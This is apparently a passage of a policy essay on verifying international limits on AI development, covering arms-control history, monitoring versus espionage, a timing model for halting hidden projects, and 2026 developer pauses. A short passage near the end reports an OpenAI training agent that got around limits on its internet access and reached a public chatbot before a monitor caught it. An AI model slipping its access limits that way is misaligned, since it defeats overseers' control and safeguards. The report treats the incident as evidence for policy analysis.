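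Coe and Vaynman looked for this trade-off in three periods that together account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose the cases for variety rather than at random, so the evidence shows that the trade-off recurs but not how often it is decisive.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the end of sanctions to disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to remove weapons Iraq no longer had.

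Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspections to the United States' simultaneous effort to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also handled Saddam's personal security. The presidential palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons project, but Saddam also lived in them. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

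American officials took the refusals as a sign of guilt. In 2002 intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq was known to be good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence didn't reassure anyone. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that inspectors had largely disarmed Iraq, but that nobody outside the country was convinced.

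Iraq had other motives too, and fear of spying explains its resistance better in the late 1990s than in the early years. Early on, it was hiding weapons work, including most of its biological programme, and its guards would delay inspectors for an hour or two while colleagues cleared a site. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it equated the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions.

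Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq could have let inspectors look anywhere if their visits had posed no danger to the regime. That is too strong, because a government that meant to restart its programmes had a reason to avoid permanent monitoring. Their claim that enough access could have settled the question is better supported, since the Iraq Survey Group did settle it. But the group had the help of an occupying army, which no government would accept as a condition of a treaty.

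Bollfrass found that analysts learned a lot about nuclear programs from which restrictions a government refused. But that inference can go badly wrong, as it did in Iraq. A country that keeps foreign inspectors out of a military data center might be building destructive AI, or it might be protecting its codes and war plans.

### Between the world wars

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' large warships and included no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Britain's Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count ships or measure guns.

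The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Conscription could turn civilians into soldiers quickly, and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Checking such limits would have required inspectors, and the Allies knew this could work because Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1918. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain opposed them.

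Britain wanted to hide its military weakness rather than a forbidden weapon. Some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had also promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

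Governments could have similar worries about AI. A state that had boasted of its computing power might not want inspectors to find idle chips and unreliable electricity.

### The Cold War

A 1951 CIA report on disarmament concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 they agreed to limit long-range missiles, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the later agreement. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on changes in Soviet rockets and launch sites. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. Later it put its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger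 and stayed on open launch pads. A 1971 American intelligence estimate explained the differences between the two kinds of rocket and did not credit better satellites. Better satellites and the separation of missiles from space rockets probably both helped, but the separation suggests that states can make verification easier by keeping military and civilian equipment apart.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, is the best example of a deal with inspections. Satellites could miss the missiles' mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed continuous access to just one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other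 missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman also attributes the timing to political upheaval, which makes a rival's intentions harder to judge. A government that had ruled out cooperation may then think it worth trying if monitoring is strict. In 1987 American officials were unsure what the new Soviet leaders wanted, and Soviet officials were watching Ronald Reagan lose support at home. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

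### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could detect the other's explosions in the air or at sea from abroad, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 visits a year when the two sides discussed inspections in 1960, and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

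The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, renewed the offer of two or three visits in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. He believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been in the room, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December 1962, President John F. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive military base, but thought the two sides could reach an agreement if it did. Khrushchev replied that inspections weren't really necessary and that he was agreeing to them only to get a treaty.

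By February the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections. It said that without them the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, but according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, advances in seismology had made the demand seem unwarranted. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Within weeks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no inspections. It left underground testing legal, and American officials began preparing larger underground tests the same month.

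The result fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the governments banned what they could monitor from outside. The argument over numbers fits less well, since four more short visits a year to limited areas would probably not have revealed much about Soviet defences. Mark Daley, in *Proving the Negative* (2026), argues that each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. Technical evidence can narrow the choice, but governments still have to make it. Opponents of a treaty can always describe another way to cheat and call the whole agreement unverifiable.

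### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe rate 24 weapons technologies on two scales to explain why some are harder to control than others. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its peaceful ones, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and the civilian economy use it, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

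| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and satellites: almost no agreements |

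Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Negotiations over anti-satellite weapons show how both problems can arise together. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The United States struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose sensitive information and create "an unacceptable risk".

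Nuclear power is also hard to distinguish from weapons work, but inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or ships. In the 1960s West Germany worried that inspectors would steal its nuclear industry's trade secrets, but not that they would expose its armed forces, and it accepted inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike from outside, with any difference hidden in the code, and both armies and companies to use AI for almost everything. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied. They deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as much military AI does.

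Large training runs are a better prospect for inspection. Daley places them between missile silos and biotechnology, because a cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial site but may serve commercial, intelligence and military users at once. If a limit covered every large run, inspectors would not have to tell military work from civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles. That would have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check, but civilian cars and lorries would have been given up too. MIRI's draft treaty would accept a similar trade-off for the most powerful AI.

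Even with a general limit, inspectors would enter buildings full of other people's secrets. American defence agencies and ordinary customers use the same company's models. Governments could reduce the danger by moving military computing to separate sites, as the Soviet Union separated its missiles from its space rockets. But they would then want to keep inspectors out of the military sites, where a covert project would be safest. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had this weakness. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

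A ban on AI built for mass harm ranks worst on both scales, because inspectors would need a project's most private records to establish its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states behave with such technologies instead of what they possess. They concede that others could then respond only after the damage was done. This approach would therefore give up on stopping a weapon meant to kill very large numbers of people before it is used.

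### Checks that reveal only compliance

Engineers hope to avoid the trade-off with cryptographic checks, which could show that a data center obeyed the rules without revealing its models or data. Physicists have worked on a similar method for confirming that two nuclear warheads are identical without revealing their design. If such checks revealed nothing else, Coe and Vaynman's model would predict that states would reach a deal.

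Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that checks would have to limit what the inspecting state collects, in a way the inspected state can see for itself. This "demonstrable control" can be awkward, because the inspecting state may have to reveal how its sensors work. It also can't help when the inspected state needs to keep the evidence of compliance secret. A register of data centers, for instance, is also a list of targets for missiles or sabotage.

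Researchers have made some progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather raw evidence of how a cluster uses its chips without a processor that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a rival's model and report only its conclusion, though this depends on favourable advances in AI.

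Inspections also face mathematical limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier proofs that quick, reliable checks aren't always possible for claims that depend on an outside judgment or measurement, such as a laboratory test of an AI-designed drug. This is true even when nobody asks for privacy. A test of whether a model can design a working pathogen might have the same problem.

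Daley's main objection is that better analysis also reveals more secrets. Suppose a data center reports only that each month's training stayed below the limit. Over a year, the timing of those reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps may show how often its chips fail. A rival could combine these reports with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements to work out when the next model will be ready. It could also store the reports and analyse them again with the AI systems available five years later, so the inspected state has to allow for what those systems might discover.

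Daley describes how this could become a cycle. A government that fears such inferences releases less data, so its rival becomes less sure that the government is complying. Politicians who dislike the deal then demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the government's fear of spying. Better AI speeds up the cycle because it helps inspectors find violations but also helps spies.

Nobody has tested how much a real system of AI checks would leak to a hostile state. Daley cites a study that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but these were much simpler than verifying a treaty. The missile factory sensor of 1987 is encouraging because both sides accepted it despite its flaws. However, it checked only one thing about each missile leaving the factory, whereas AI monitors would continuously record a country's most valuable industry. Daley wants both countries to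 start testing candidate systems now, before either has a negotiating position to defend. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring for a later ban on all nuclear tests.

### A leader who expects to stay ahead

Some governments would refuse inspections even if their privacy were perfectly protected. Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Both might want it if they expected the race to continue and neither thought a small lead would last. Each would get some warning of the other's progress and avoid the cost of emergency responses to surprises.

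A leader who expects a lasting advantage has reason to avoid giving warning, which would give the other side time to catch up, steal the technology or attack. In the worked example, the weapon gained its builder 5 of the 10 units at stake. If it gained more than about 6.1, even certain detection wouldn't make the deal worth keeping. Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful result, that a deal is possible however large the prize, but only if the rival reacts before the project succeeds and offers enough in return. A country months away from decisive superiority might doubt that either condition would hold. It would also have to give up its lead now in exchange for promises that its rival could break later.

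The country that is behind has more reason to sign, which is why Plan A's supporters think China might accept enforced parity. But it may also prefer to wait. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to discuss arms control until it catches up with the United States.

Uncertainty about who is ahead, or about whether a lead would last, makes governments more likely to accept inspections. Leaders who can't tell whether they would win have more use for a warning about their rival. But a government confident enough to refuse may be wrong about its lead, and without inspections its rivals can't easily show it the mistake.

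## Why a warning may not lead to a halt in time

Spies may find a hidden AI project even when its government keeps inspectors out. Officials then have to rule out innocent explanations, settle who has the power to act, use that power, and check that the work has ended. In three secret weapons programmes, the time from the first strong suspicion to a halt ranged from eight months to 13 years.

| Programme | From suspicion to confirmation | From confirmation to halt | Proof that the work ended |
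|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About ten years, counting from the 1979 anthrax outbreak | Two and a half years | Never complete |
| Syria's reactor | About two years | About six months | International inspectors decided in 2011 that the bombed building was very likely a reactor |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About four months | About four months | Police searched the cult's buildings and prosecutors tried its leaders |

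An AI project could finish faster than most of these responses. In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency learns that a state institute abroad, which officially designs medicines, has rented several thousand AI chips and stopped sending its scientists to conferences.

### Evidence with an innocent explanation

These clues fit a weapons project, but they also fit an institute protecting a valuable drug. More evidence of the same kind may not help much, because secret weapons projects are so rare. Suppose one in 1,000 similar institutes hides one. A test that flags 90 percent of guilty institutes and only 1 percent of innocent ones would flag about 11 of the 1,000, and about ten of those would be innocent. A flagged institute would have only about an 8 percent chance of being guilty.

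If an institute failed both the first test and a second one of the same quality, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, that chance would rise to 89 percent. But the second test would take time, and it would wrongly clear one guilty institute in ten.

Acting on the first test result can do lasting damage. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan because a soil sample reportedly contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory made medicines, and the US government never publicly proved that it made anything else. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which also relied on weak evidence of weapons, was a far worse mistake.

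Such mistakes also make leaders slower to act the next time. In 2007 Israel asked the United States to bomb Syria's reactor. President George W. Bush later wrote that he refused because American agencies could not confirm that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel had much the same evidence and bombed the reactor itself.

### Evidence that an agency cannot show

Suppose the agency's best evidence is a record of a meeting that only 12 people attended. Showing the record to other governments may persuade them, but the institute's security staff would then have only 12 suspects. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal that another state has broken the rules, but hold back to protect their sources and methods.

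An international organisation can help if it keeps secrets. An intelligence agency can then show its evidence only to the organisation's analysts, who investigate without revealing where the tip came from. Carnegie and Carson examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation and new data on intelligence disclosures. They found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear sites fell. The IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, so better secrecy may be only part of the cause.

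This solution gives states that supply intelligence quiet influence over the organisation, and other members have to accept conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both spy agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to checking compliance with arms control agreements. No comparable organisation exists for AI.

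A government may also keep quiet because publicity could weaken the rule it wants to enforce. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that news of a violation shows everyone that cheating is more common than they thought, and makes the cheater look more threatening to its neighbours. If the agency announced that the institute was building destructive AI, other countries might start projects of their own. The United States did not give the IAEA its evidence about Syria's reactor until April 2008, seven months after Israel destroyed the building.

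### Powers that nobody uses

The institute belongs to the state, so the local police will not search it. If a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention covered AI, another member state could demand a challenge inspection of the institute.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty organisation's executive council has 12 hours to block a request for an inspection, and needs a three-quarters majority to do so. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, though it can negotiate the boundary of the site and conceal unrelated secrets. It must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. A state could easily delete an AI model or move a copy in those four and a half days, though it would have little time to dismantle a chemical plant.

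No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although routine inspections are common. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 routine inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never requested a challenge inspection there.

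Syria is a more striking example. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at sites they linked to Syrian chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the United States hadn't requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. After the strike, the Defense Department admitted that Syria had probably kept some ability to attack again.

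An accuser might have several reasons not to request an inspection. It would have to reveal some of its evidence. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused would claim to be innocent and might demand an inspection of the accuser in return. The states that attacked Syria also wanted to punish the use of chemical weapons there, which an inspection would not have done.

The longer a power to search goes unused, the more hostile its first use will seem. The Arms Control Association (2021) therefore urges members to set a precedent by using it. For AI, Scher suggests making searches less political by having an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve each warrant. The judge would still need to see evidence, so the agency would again have to decide whether to risk exposing its source.

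A government can also defy the inspectors. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The crisis led to a deal in 1994 that froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years, but reaching it took another 20 months.

### Proof that the work has stopped

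If the host government gives in and closes the institute, inspectors can seal the building and count the chips, but the government could move the researchers and a copy of the model to another site under another name. An earlier halt is easier to confirm, because there is no finished model to copy.

The target may also remove the evidence. When IAEA inspectors reached the site of Syria's reactor in June 2008, Syria had already cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. Although the reactor had been a large concrete structure at a known location, the inspectors needed almost three more years to reach a conclusion.

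### A simple timing model

A simple, illustrative model shows how these delays affect the chance of an early halt, though nobody has measured its inputs for AI. Suppose outsiders detect a project at a constant rate of h per month, the project takes T months, and the response takes L months from the first serious clue to the halt. Outsiders must then detect the project in its first T − L months to stop it in time.

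The chance that a project stays hidden for t months is exp(−ht). The chance of an early halt is therefore:

1 − exp(−h(T − L)) if T is greater than L, and zero otherwise

| Project length (T) | Response time (L) | Detection rate per month (h) | Chance of an early halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 12 months | 0.05 | 70% |
| 15 months | 12 months | 0.05 | 14% |
| 15 months | 12 months | 0.10 | 26% |
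| 15 months | 6 months | 0.05 | 36% |

At a rate of 0.05 per month, outsiders would wait 20 months on average for their first serious clue. A response time of 12 months is longer than the Japanese police took with Aum Shinrikyo, but less than half as long as the response to Syria's reactor.

For the 15-month project, halving the response time helps more than doubling the detection rate. Doubling the detection rate doubles the chance of a clue in each of the three useful months, while halving the response time increases the useful months from three to nine. For the 36-month project, doubling the detection rate helps more, because it raises the chance of a clue in time to 91 percent, compared with 78 percent for halving the response time. In general, halving the response time is better when the project takes less than one and a half times as long as the response.

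Assuming a constant detection rate is probably too optimistic, because projects are hardest to detect at the start. Suppose the 36-month project were undetectable for the first 18 months and had twice the constant detection rate after that. The average rate would be the same, but the chance of an early halt would fall from 70 to 45 percent.

The model also assumes governments can simply choose their response time. They could shorten it by acting on weaker evidence, but they would then attack or close more innocent institutes. A safer way to shorten it is to prepare, for example by agreeing who will judge the evidence and by training inspectors.

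If a team can fine-tune an open-weight model in a few weeks, even a two-month response is too slow, and better detection during the project makes no difference. Governments would need a warning before the project began, limits on which models the team could download, or defences against the attack.

### Whether projects are getting faster

If AI research is speeding up, projects may leave less time to respond to a warning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

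METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, which software can grade, not to messier work.

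The model gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Suppose a covert project would once have taken 36 months, all of its work sped up equally, and the detection rate stayed at 0.05 and the response time at 12 months.

| Speed-up | Project length | Chance of an early halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 70% |
| 1.4 times | 26 months | 50% |
| 1.9 times | 19 months | 29% |
| 2.8 times | 13 months | 4% |

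This probably overstates the change. A project also has to wait for chips, electricity and laboratory results, which AI does not speed up as much. If these waits took up half of the 36 months, doing the other half 1.9 times as fast would shorten the project only to about 27 months, and the chance of an early halt would be 54 percent. METR also studied a company that had far more chips than a covert group could hide and better models than the public can use.

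But AI might make a shortage of chips less of an obstacle. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers' labour is only one ingredient of progress, so AI must have sped up labour by much more than a factor of two. In Cotra's simple model, research speed rises with the square root of labour and the square root of compute for experiments, so making research two to three times faster with the same compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

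In the same model, ten times the labour makes up for having only a tenth of the experimental compute. A hidden project with a tenth of a leading company's experimental compute could therefore do research as fast as that company did before AI helped, if it had equally good AI and enough extra chips to run it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, stresses that the figure of ten is very uncertain.

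Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to obtain the full report. The redactions resemble the disclosure dilemma, except that Anthropic was protecting trade secrets instead of spies.

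A warning can take months even when the developer cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgment 16 weeks after that date. AI could help governments sift evidence faster, but ministers, judges and allies would still need time to decide.

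### Why insiders rarely stop a closed project

An insider could help others detect a secret project sooner and establish its purpose. The project's leaders try to prevent such disclosures, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how well they can succeed.

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people. Most of them, including workers who monitored dials, did not know that they were helping to build a bomb, so they could not object to it.

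The leaders also choose who joins, and doubters tend to leave. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after hearing that Germany had given up on a bomb, and agreed not to tell colleagues why. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience. His departure did not slow the project, and it removed someone who might have objected later.

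Those who stayed had nobody outside to appeal to. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition urging President Harry Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. They had to send it through the project's managers, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. They could have been imprisoned for taking it to a newspaper instead.

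Insiders who leak secrets can make the problem worse. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, which used them to build its own bomb sooner. An insider at a destructive AI project might likewise give the model to a rival government instead of reporting the project to someone who wanted it stopped.

Leaders can get insiders to report wrongdoing by asking them, but a leader who approved of a secret project would have no reason to ask. Scher cites a 1973 order in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. The answers filled nearly 700 pages, and some of the abuses dated from the 1950s. Employees had known about them for years, and many reported them only when the director asked.

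### Developers that stopped themselves

Willing developers can stop much faster. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and abandoned the agent's training run for good.

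The pause was the company's second in three months, after a two-week halt to some training in August. Work resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay did not follow an incident, and smaller experiments continued. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

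These pauses show that stopping a large training run is technically easy. They are weak evidence that a hostile builder could be stopped, because each company detected or anticipated the problem itself, had full authority over the work, and wanted to be safe. A team building AI for mass harm would ignore the warning. Both companies also meant to continue later, so they had no need to give up their chips, staff or results. Outsiders mostly had to trust the companies' statements that the work had stopped.

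### A secret request that became public

The closest recent case to a government halting AI work in secret concerns code-breaking. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration then asked them to pause, partly for fear that China might steal the results.

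The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The government and the companies had discussed the problem privately since the summer, and the request became public in early December. On 5 December the companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some encryption, but they did not announce a pause. Three days later the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for one, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

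If the reports are right, a government can respond within months when developers bring the warning themselves. The NSA did not have to find the work, prove what it was for or expose a source. A hostile builder would provide none of that help and could ignore a request to pause. Even in this case, VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

If the research were confined to a team that works with the NSA, it might also continue there, because breaking codes is part of the NSA's job. The agency may have good reasons to study the weaknesses, but a foreign government would have little reason to believe the work had stopped.

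In this case, the NSA issued a public warning and guidance on stronger encryption, so banks and other companies could start to protect themselves. A public warning about a hidden project could also help people prepare, but it would prompt the builder to move, hide or hurry, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it learned that the police were coming.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials prevented a disaster or reacted to false alarms, so other governments can learn little from these cases about how quickly a halt can work.
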